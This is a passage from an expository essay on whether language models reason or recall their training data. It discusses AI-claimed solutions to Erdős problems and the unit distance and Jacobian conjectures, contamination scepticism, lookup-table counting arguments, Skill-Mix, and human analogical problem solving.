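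One weakness is that developers know the target and could choose a design or training method that favors curved geometry, without adding any modern text. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes that developers submit their system's design and training procedure before an expert committee chooses a historical breakthrough. The committee would also prepare a dataset with all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing from after it. Preparing this dataset would be difficult, according to the article, and the testers would have to retrain the system for each breakthrough.

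A system that passed such a test could hardly have retrieved the theory from its training data. Failure would be much weaker evidence about whether it can reason, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

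## New results in mathematics and science

Researchers can also look for discoveries by current models, without training a model on old text. If nobody has published a solution to a problem, a model should have none to recall, so a correct solution should be new. It may also combine known methods in a new way or use a new method. This test only works if the problem really is open, and several problems that people announced as solved by AI turned out to have been solved before.

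### Old solutions to "open" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them and their status on a website, where "open" means only that he hasn't seen a solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems.

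Weil deleted the post, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought models were then most useful for basic research tasks such as searching the literature.

Neither the answers nor the methods were new. GPT-5 had pointed to the papers rather than presenting recalled solutions as its own. The mistake was to treat the label "open" as evidence that no solution existed.

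A case from December 2025 is harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price got a language model to write a proof for Problem 333. Within hours, somebody pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977. The model may have recalled his answer or worked it out. A proof that differed from Erdős's would be evidence against recall. A few days later, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

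They also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier. A model may therefore fail on an open problem partly because it has been told that the problem is unsolved.

Old solutions are common enough that an AI's solution to a problem marked as open may not be new. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 of the conjectures marked as open on Bloom's site. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. So 69% of the 13 solutions were not new. Forgotten solutions are less of a worry for famous problems, because many experts would have noticed them.

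### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, which happens when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, he used a square grid. If the points have whole-number coordinates, each point far from the edge has 12 neighbors at distance 5, because 5² = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances and gives about 6n pairs.

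With better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement, and most experts agreed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

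Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version with comments (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). Their ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2. Mathematicians substantially improved on the original result within weeks.

Both constructions treat the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. If a number u has size 1, then x and x + u are one unit apart, so the aim is to find many such u. One example is (3 + 4i)/5, which comes from factoring the prime 5 as (2 + i)(2 − i) and dividing the first factor by the second. Each additional prime that factors this way gives more choices of u, so Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes.

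The new proof fixes the primes and changes the number system. It uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomials, such as √5. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its elements. In the simplified proof, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors in a field of degree 2f, and the number of suitable u is at least

(k + 1)^f / h

Here k is a whole number that the mathematicians choose, and h, the class number, measures how far the field is from having unique factorization. For the fields in the proof, h stays below C^f for some fixed C, so a large enough k makes the number of suitable u grow exponentially with f. The final arrangement has n points, where n is at most B^f, and at least A^f / 2 unit distances, where A is larger than B. The number of unit distances is therefore at least ½ n^(log A / log B), and the exponent stays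 above 1 however large n gets.

### What was new in the proof

Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to construct suitable fields, and other mathematicians had used such fields to build codes and to pack spheres. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar method to find the numbers u. Alon and colleagues identify the use of fields of ever higher degree as a novel ingredient. The answer and the combination were new, but the proof probably doesn't meet the requirement for a new procedure, because sequences of fields of growing degree had already helped with other problems.

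The combination was not obvious. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural generalization of Erdős's grid to any fixed field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "very scary" because such attempts often fail. After the disproof, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, which suggests that the approach was new to the area.

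There is also evidence that the model did not recall the proof. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a model repeating what it had read would have said it was true. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and reports that it tried a vast array of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, before it reached the crucial one and worked it out methodically. A written chain of thought may not be faithful, but a model that had stored the solution would be unlikely to need so many failed attempts. The original argument also did not use a stronger published result by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna that would have simplified it.

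Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used work by these three mathematicians. If so, the model recalled some of the ideas it needed and worked out how to combine them. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper does not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. She writes that readers would assume a human author had not known the earlier work, but they can't assume this about a model trained on it.

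A second model provides further evidence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes software that coordinates many AI agents in long research projects. After OpenAI's announcement, its developers ran the software on the same problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The paper reports that after 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft and had independently found the central structure of OpenAI's solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the disproof, so it is unlikely to have learned the solution in training. However, the developers knew the conjecture was false, and even a small hint of this would have made the task easier.

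### Measuring a discovery in hints

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits add 1,024 to the difficulty, and 20 bits add about a million.

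For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more. If experts gave a counterexample a 5% chance, for instance, the hint to look for one would be worth 4.3 bits (−log₂ 0.05) instead of one bit. He guesses that the total is fairly small, and smaller than for Guth and Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, though he says he is speculating wildly.

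This resembles Chollet's formula for generalization difficulty, with an expert's knowledge in place of the shortest program for the training data. Its practical advantage is that one can ask experts which hints they would have needed. It may also explain why Bloom and Gowers were impressed by the result but found a counterexample less striking than a proof would have been. Wood believes that a group with the nine mathematicians' expertise would have found a counterexample in a similar time, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Shankar nevertheless concludes that models can have "original ingenious ideas". These views are compatible, because a proof that experts could find with three hints still takes reasoning to find without the hints.

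### Checking that a result is correct

A solution's novelty matters only if the solution is correct. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof. This version assumes two earlier results, one from Golod and Shafarevich and one from Shafarevich alone, which the researchers checked by hand. A formal proof therefore shows which earlier results an argument depends on, but not how the model came to combine them.

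The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easier to check. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much a map stretches small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate reverses it.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, but the map sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Anyone can confirm both facts by calculation. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several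 independent mathematicians have done so, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

The answer was clearly new, since a published example this short would have ended the dispute long ago. But the formula doesn't show whether finding it took a new combination of methods, a new procedure or a long search among candidates. Alpöge also took part in the work, so the result is weaker evidence about what the model can do alone.

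OpenAI claimed a larger result in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and an open problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop infinite values in a finite time. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a construction in which this happens, citing OpenAI's own report. A company's report isn't enough to establish that such a construction is correct, let alone which of its methods are new.

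### How often models succeed

Wood points out that a single success doesn't show how often a model has wrongly claimed a proof. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

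A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra found a counterexample for Problem 74 and a proof for Problem 126. In additional attempts, often with larger budgets, it also solved Problems 1, 548 and 571. It solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, but none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts. Success therefore seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck.

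These figures probably underestimate how often Astra could find a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The unit distance disproof was 18 pages, but a Lean version that also derived a deep result from first principles had 1.2 million lines.

As far as anyone knows, the five answers are new. Epoch AI argues that no model whose training data end before August 2026 can have learned them. This is plausible for prominent problems, but the GPT-5 episode shows that a problem with "no known solution" may have a published one that people haven't found. When Epoch AI published the results, mathematicians had not yet analyzed the methods. Three of the five are proofs, and Gowers had found it harder to imagine a model without deep insight producing a proof than producing a counterexample. But some proofs may also need only short hints.

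### Facts seen only once

Uzunoglu and colleagues offer a statistical explanation of how a model trained on known facts can produce true facts that were unknown. It starts with an estimate of what a sample has missed. Suppose that 1,000 documents state one fact each, and 200 of these facts occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next document will state an unseen fact is 200/1,000, or 20%. This chance is called the missing probability mass, and the fraction 200/1,000 is the monofact rate, μ. If nearly every fact had occurred many times, we would expect few new ones.

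Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this idea to explain hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. If a model's probabilities match how often statements really occur, it should put about 20% of its probability on statements outside these documents. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods, and discovery is practically impossible.

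Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without settling them. They call these statements the frontier, and each one has a probability between α and β of being true. For every false statement a model makes on the frontier, it can then expect between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, this means between three and nine false statements for each discovery. Under further assumptions, the expected probability D that an output is a discovery satisfies, with high confidence,

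α(1 − ρ)(μ − CE − s₁) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + CE + s₂)

CE is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and s₁ and s₂ are correction terms that are small in favorable cases. If we ignore the corrections and set μ = 0.2, CE = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, then D lies between 0.75% and 6.25%.

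The bounds limit how often a model makes discoveries, but they don't show how it recognizes a plausible statement. The formula would be the same whether the model reasoned or relied on some cruder sense of what resembles the truth.

### Predicting materials and DNA edits

To test the theory, the researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from the November 2024 version of a database. They then tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each model received a list of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula.

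The researchers varied the share of training examples whose set of elements occurred only once. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of materials when no set of elements was unique, 22.5% when half of the examples had a unique set, and 27.8% when all of them did. Without the structural description, the figures were 13.9%, 15.3% and 20.6%. The increase also appeared when they held the number of different element sets fixed, so greater variety alone does not explain it. The increase disappeared when they trained the model for three or five passes instead of one.

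In the genomics experiment, each model received a sequence of 200 DNA bases and had to find the one edit that would change the sequence's activity in three types of cells by given amounts. The researchers counted a training sequence as seen once if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other. Again, both models found more of the right edits when sequences seen once made up more of the training data.

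The theory explains only part of these results. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the 2024 database, a higher monofact rate led to more discoveries and more false formulas, as the theory predicts. But on the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was outside the training data at every monofact rate, so the extra discoveries came from better guesses rather than more unseen output. The researchers attribute this to differences between the older and newer materials, and their bounds need not apply when the materials differ in this way. They also counted sets of elements seen once, while the theory is about individual statements.

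The formulas in the test were new, but a model can produce a new formula by using a familiar procedure. For example, if a model has learned that aluminum usually has a charge of +3 and oxygen −2, it can balance the charges and propose Al₂O₃ without having seen that formula. The experiments therefore show that models can go beyond stored answers, but not that they use new procedures.

### Can software check novelty?

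Systems that generate research ideas often include an automatic novelty check, which compares a proposal with earlier papers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven such checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* They had a language model disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals, each in four ways. A check should reject a disguised proposal if the original paper is on its list of earlier work, and accept it if the researchers remove the original from the list. A check should also accept 400 model-generated ideas that did not appear in earlier papers but partly matched later ones. The table shows four of the seven checks and ClaimNov, which the researchers developed.

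| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original on the list (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Ideas rejected that later papers partly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper, but only because it rejected nearly everything. A rejection was 1.06 times as likely when the original was on the list as when it wasn't (380/359), so a rejection is almost no evidence about whether an idea is new. For ClaimNov, the ratio was about 20.

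ClaimNov divides a proposal into claims and compares each with earlier work. This suits results like the unit distance disproof, in which some parts are old and others new. When the researchers added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov still accepted 91, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. It was much worse at finding the source of an old contribution. For each of 160 conference papers, reviewers had named an earlier paper that contained one of the contributions, and ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first in only 21% of cases.

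All the papers were about AI, and the same Claude model disguised them and judged their novelty, which could bias the results. The test with disguised papers was also easier than a real search, because the original was on a list of at most 20 papers. With the Erdős problems, the hard part had been finding the right papers.

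## Can the claim that it was in the training data be refuted?

When nobody can find an earlier solution, a sceptic can still say that something similar must have been in the training data. This is sometimes right, as it was for GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. But trillions of tokens contain something similar to almost anything, so the claim means little until the sceptic explains what she means by "similar" and what evidence would count against the claim.

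### Deciding what counts as similar

Suppose a model solves (7 - 4) * 7 and a sceptic says it had seen a similar problem. She might mean the same expression, a paraphrase of it, or any problem of the form (a - b) * c. Each is a definite claim that a thorough search of the training data could refute. But her claim can't be refuted if she moves to a looser meaning whenever a search finds nothing.

Someone who claims that an answer was in the training data can decide before searching what counts as a match. The result of the search is then evidence about whether the model recalled the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she counts paraphrases, and that a search finds one for 90% of the problems a model recalls and 20% of those it works out. If the search finds none, the odds that the model recalled the answer fall by a factor of eight (0.10 / 0.80). If she can instead loosen the definition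 until something matches, she will find a match for every problem of either kind, so a match is not evidence that the model recalled the answer.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, distinguishes ordinary checks for contamination from "blanket contamination dismissal", which treats contamination as an objection to every result without specifying what would answer it. He asks sceptics to name, before the evidence arrives, a testable criterion that would also count if a person met it. It seems fair to ask the same of people who claim that a model reasons. They could say, for example, how large a drop in accuracy on altered problems would change their minds.

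A sceptic should also predict what the model will do, because a similar document may have been in the training data without affecting the answer. She could predict that the model will fail if the numbers in the problem change, or if developers retrain it without the similar documents. *GSM-Symbolic* tested the first prediction.

### Tables too large to exist

A counting argument can rule out some kinds of storage without searching the training data. It comes from an older debate about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's.

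In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block objected to the Turing test by describing a machine that only looks up its replies. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes this machine as storing a sensible reply to anything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of up to, say, an hour. The replies might be those of a fictional Aunt Bertha. The machine would pass the test, but any intelligence in its replies would be Aunt Bertha's. Block concluded that behavior alone cannot establish intelligence, and that how a machine produces the behavior also matters.

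Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that such a machine is logically possible but denies that it could exist. In a supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information. An hour of conversation then carries 60,000 bits, so there are 2^60,000 possible hour-long conversations, or roughly 10^18,000.

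Shieber then assumes, very generously, that a memory can hold one bit in every Planck volume (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ cubic meters). With a memory of S bits, the machine can pass a test lasting at most about log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds.

- A memory the size of the universe would last 36.6 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old, and so ten times as large in his calculation, this would rise only to 37.2 seconds.
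- The machine also has to fetch each reply in time, and signals cannot travel faster than light. This reduces the limit to 26.9 seconds.
- A memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimeter, would last 5.6 seconds.

A judge can therefore rule out Block's machine by talking for a minute. Shieber adds that this defeats only Block's argument and does not prove that whatever passes the test is intelligent.

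The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a similar argument about arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagines a person who cannot add but has to give the sum of any list of twenty 10-digit numbers. Book A contains the answer to every possible list, so the person only has to look it up. Levesque agrees that this is not adding, but Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which he puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ and others usually estimate at around 10⁸⁰. A partial table wouldn't help, because one with 10²⁰ entries would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

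The same reasoning works for a language model that adds two 20-digit numbers. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, and so 8.1 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs. Olmo 3's pretraining data had 5.9 × 10¹² tokens. Even if every token were a different solved sum, the data would cover fewer than one pair in 10²⁷.

The model's capacity is an even tighter limit. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 could store fewer than 400 million answers of this length. If the tester chooses the numbers at random and a model without a calculator gets most of a few hundred such sums right, the model can't have recalled the answers. The numbers need to be random because somebody may already have written down a sum like a string of twenty 1s plus a string of twenty 2s.

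### A stored procedure is small

Levesque's Book B, which is more like a pamphlet, contains a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. The first looks up two digits in the table. The second uses that lookup to add one digit to a three-digit number. The third repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Levesque argues that people who memorize Book B are really adding, even if they have never heard of addition. They learned the whole method from a book, so Levesque's standard does not require a new procedure.

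Counting the possible sums can rule out that the training data contained every answer, but not that it contained the method. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the possible sums by a hundred, while the instructions for adding them stay the same length. The web surely contains thousands of explanations of how to add, so a sceptic who says that the method was in the training data is right, and no test with longer numbers will prove her wrong.

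Levesque also considers a case in between. Book C comes with a device that stores all 10²⁰ sums of two 10-digit numbers, about the most that anybody could build in 2009. Someone who uses the device once to add two of these numbers is only looking up the answer. But Levesque says that someone who uses it repeatedly to add twenty of them, and does the carrying himself, is adding in base 10¹⁰ instead of base 10. So looking up a sum can completely answer one problem and be a single step in solving another.

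This gives a rough minimum for how much a model must do besides recall sums. Training data the size of Olmo 3's could hold at most a complete table of sums of two six-digit numbers, which has 10¹² entries. Even a model that had memorized this unrealistic table would have to split each 20-digit number into at least four blocks, look up four sums and carry between them.

A sceptic may reply that nobody means a complete table, just a large store of examples and some tricks for adapting them. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that anyone who appeals to a table must mean an exhaustive one, not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That rule is useful here too, because if the tricks can turn stored examples into the right answer for nearly any pair of numbers, they amount to a procedure for adding. The sceptic and her opponent then agree about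 what the model does and disagree only about whether to call it reasoning.

### Counting combinations of skills

Most of what people ask of language models is harder to count than sums. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) extended the counting argument to writing in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all k skills.

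For example, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about dueling that combined a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. It wrote as a boastful duelist whose victory is "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". It used four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when asked to check.

The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could use combinations that were not in its training data. Let p_s be the average share of sentences that use a given skill, p_t the average share that are about a given topic, and L the number of sentences in the data. If skills and topics occur independently, the data contain on average at most

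p_s^k × p_t × L

examples of each combination. When this number is below 1, it is also an upper limit on the share of combinations that appear in the data at all. If the model succeeds on a share α of the combinations, at least 1 − (p_s^k × p_t × L) / α of its successes must be on combinations that the data lack.

After removing the 17 most common skills, Yu and colleagues estimated that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10¹⁰. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

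| Skills to combine | Examples per combination in the data, at most | GPT-4's success rate | Share of successes that must be new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | at least 42% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | at least 98% |

They conclude that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", a well-known term for language models as systems that stitch together text without regard to its meaning. The argument is clever because nobody has to search for the combinations. But the result for five skills is fragile, because the researchers checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and some skills probably appear together, for instance in books about rhetoric. The guarantee would disappear if combinations of five skills occurred 1.7 times as often as the estimate allows, whereas combinations of six would have to occur 80 times as often.

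The frequencies also come from RedPajama, an open collection of text, because GPT-4's training data are private. If GPT-4 learned from ten times as many sentences, at least 87% of the successes with six skills would still be new, but there would be no guarantee that any of those with five were. The six-skill result is limited by its small sample. The researchers tested at most 100 combinations, so a success rate of 8% means at most eight texts. GPT-4 also graded the texts, and people checked some of the results.

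Yu and colleagues deliberately chose skills that would have been in every model's training data, since each has an entry or listing in Wikipedia. So their result is evidence that models can combine known skills in new ways, but not that they can produce new procedures. Writing a text to satisfy several constraints at once may itself be a procedure that GPT-4 learned from examples with other skills.

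### Mossel's charge against the other side

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel makes the opposite complaint in *The Refutability Gap* (2026). He argues that claims of reasoning and discovery by language models are themselves irrefutable, because outsiders lack the means to disprove them. He appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be one that evidence could disprove.

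Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, and Mossel adds that even open data might contain a discovery in another formulation or language. Companies also keep updating their models, so the original team may be unable to repeat its own experiment. Reports seldom include the full conversation with the model, so readers cannot tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. Failed attempts tend to go unreported, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

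He therefore wants four things to be public:

1. the training algorithm (T);
2. the training data, with an effective tool for searching them (D);
3. the trained model (A);
4. the full transcript of the interaction with it (P).

All four would be valuable because other researchers could then search the data for earlier solutions, retrain the model without particular documents, run it on altered problems, and look for hints in the prompts. But Mossel goes too far when he says that refutability requires full disclosure. Mathematicians refuted the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems without access to its training data, because published papers already contained the solutions.

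A single document containing a result can confirm the claim that the result was in the training data, but only a complete search of the data can refute it. The claim that a result is new is easier to refute, because one earlier document containing the result is enough. Popper held that unrestricted claims that something exists cannot be falsified. Publishing a dataset restricts the claim about training data to a finite collection that researchers can search. Mossel's demand for open data is therefore at least as important for refuting sceptics as for refuting the people he criticizes.

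His charge is strongest when the only earlier solution might be in private material, such as a licensed book or a user's conversation with a model. Outsiders could not find that solution even if they suspected it existed. But they can give a closed model altered problems or secret tasks, and a bad result would count against the claim that the model reasons. If they had to wait for all four disclosures, they couldn't test the leading commercial models.

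Mossel also connects novelty to the legal debate about the use of other people's data. He asks whether models read other people's work and then reason for themselves, or memorize the work and present it as their own. This combines the question of whether a model reasoned with the question of whether it credited its sources, and the two can have different answers. A model could work out a proof for itself using an idea that still needs a citation, or it could cite every source correctly without having worked anything out.

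### What open training data can settle

With open data, researchers can determine whether an exact sentence is present. Searches by meaning are less conclusive because they miss some paraphrases and may cover only a sample of the data. The search for duplicates in Olmo 3's data found none of the MuSR murder mysteries, but it covered only 1% of the pretraining data. If the full data contain m duplicates of a story, scattered at random, the chance that a 1% sample misses them all is 0.99^m. This is 99% for one duplicate, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. Finding none therefore makes it unlikely that there are hundreds of duplicates of a given mystery, but it is almost no evidence about whether there is one.

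A full search would remove this problem but cost about a hundred times as much. It might still miss a solution written in another language or an unfamiliar notation, as Mossel warns.

Open training data can weaken the general argument that a model must have seen a problem to solve it. If a small open model solves problems that are demonstrably absent from its training data, there is less reason to suspect that a larger model's success on similar problems comes from answers that leaked into its training data. Open data can't settle the dispute about which steps are basic, or show what a closed model learned from.

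### A hypothesis that no evidence can move

Suppose a sceptic knows that the training data are public, that a full search finds no duplicates, and that the model solves the altered problems and still solves them after retraining without the most similar documents. She still maintains that the model is only drawing on something similar.

Gilestro has a formal argument against this kind of position. His target is the idea that a system behaves intelligently but lacks some hidden essence, such as "real understanding". Let I be the hypothesis that the system is functionally intelligent, B the evidence from its behavior, M the evidence about its mechanism, and E the presence of the essence. If E makes no difference to what anyone would observe, then P(B, M | I, E) is the same whether or not E is present. By Bayes' rule,

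P(E | B, M, I) = P(E | I)

The evidence does not change the probability of E. Such a hypothesis is called non-identifiable, because no amount of data can distinguish it from its negation. The same argument applies if E is the claim that an answer came from "something similar" in the training data, with no limit on what counts as similar.

This doesn't prove that the claim is false. Gilestro argues for dropping it by appealing to Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than the evidence requires. He also accepts that his argument does not apply to sceptics who say in advance what evidence would distinguish the two cases.

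Most claims about training data have observable consequences. For example, a model that memorized a problem may still give the old answer after the numbers are changed. Whether a particular page was in the data is a question of fact, even if only the company can check. Such claims are hard to test when the data are private, but the claim that the data contained something "similar" is impossible to test if the word can be redefined to fit any result.

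The constitutive reading, on which novelty is part of what reasoning means, leads to a disagreement that searching the training data can't resolve. Its supporters can define exactly what they mean by a stored procedure, and they can find the one for addition in the training data. Their opponents can accept both points and still say that the model reasoned when it applied the procedure to two new 20-digit numbers.

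## Do people also reason with procedures learned from others?

Nearly everyone who can add two 20-digit numbers learned the method at school, and few would say that this disqualifies them from reasoning. The comparison leads to an argument from parity, or equal treatment:

1. People mostly solve problems with methods that they learned from others.
2. When they apply such a method to a new problem, we call it reasoning.
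3. Whether something counts as reasoning should not depend on whether a person or a machine does it.
4. Therefore, a model can't be disqualified from reasoning merely because it learned its method from others.

Most proofs, medical diagnoses and legal arguments follow patterns that people learned as students. Someone might object to the second premise on the grounds that a pupil who follows a recipe for addition is only calculating, but that objection would apply to these cases too.

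Reasoning therefore doesn't require a new procedure. Testing models on new problems still makes sense, since examiners do the same with students. This also doesn't establish that any model reasons. To reason, a model must use its method in a way relevantly similar to how people use theirs, instead of recalling the answer.

According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), a network that has learned a general algorithm for addition can be competent at it even if its algorithm is nothing like the one people use.

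In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) denies that language models reason, but his argument doesn't depend on whether their methods are new. He treats a language model as a function that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. In his view, the output can look like reasoning because the model has learned statistical regularities, but nothing guarantees that it is logically consistent. However, this description also fits a program that does long division on a limited page, since it gives each possible next token a probability of 0 or 1. And if reasoning required guaranteed consistency, people wouldn't count as reasoning either.

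### A solution from another field

People might often devise their own methods, so the claim that they mostly use learned ones needs some support. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem about a doctor whose rays can destroy a tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once.

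Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The table shows how many students then thought of using rays from several directions, including those whose answer was incomplete.

| Before the tumor problem | Told that a story might help? | Found the solution |
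|---|---|---|
| No story | no | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story | yes | 76% of 47 |
| Story with the same troop movements, but for a parade | yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story memorized along with two irrelevant stories | yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story memorized along with two irrelevant stories | no | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story memorized alone | no | 41% of 17 |

The hint didn't explain how the story was relevant. Students who had memorized three stories remembered the fortress story about equally well with and without the hint. Three of the 15 students who didn't get the hint succeeded, but two of them gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one noticed the connection.

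Pedone et al. (2001) summarize this and later work by Gick and Holyoak. About 10% of participants found the solution without a story, about 30% found it with one, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint. People use examples more when they come from the same field as the problem. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), several studies found that beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use worked examples as guides.

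So most of the students did not invent the solution, but could use it once they had it and knew to look for it. They still had to work out that weak rays correspond to small groups of soldiers, and that a body, like the fortress, can be approached from many sides. This seems to have taken reasoning, even though the idea came from a story.

Gick and Holyoak caution against generalizing from a single problem and a few stories, and some of their groups were very small. The students had also memorized the stories in what looked like a separate experiment, which may have hidden the stories' connection to the problem. Still, the results suggest giving a hint to a model that fails on a problem with unfamiliar wording, since the model may know the right method without connecting it to the problem.

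### Familiar content helps people too

Critics often argue that a model isn't reasoning if its accuracy drops when a problem's content changes but its logic doesn't. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested both people and models for such drops, using newly written problems to avoid any that the models had seen in training.

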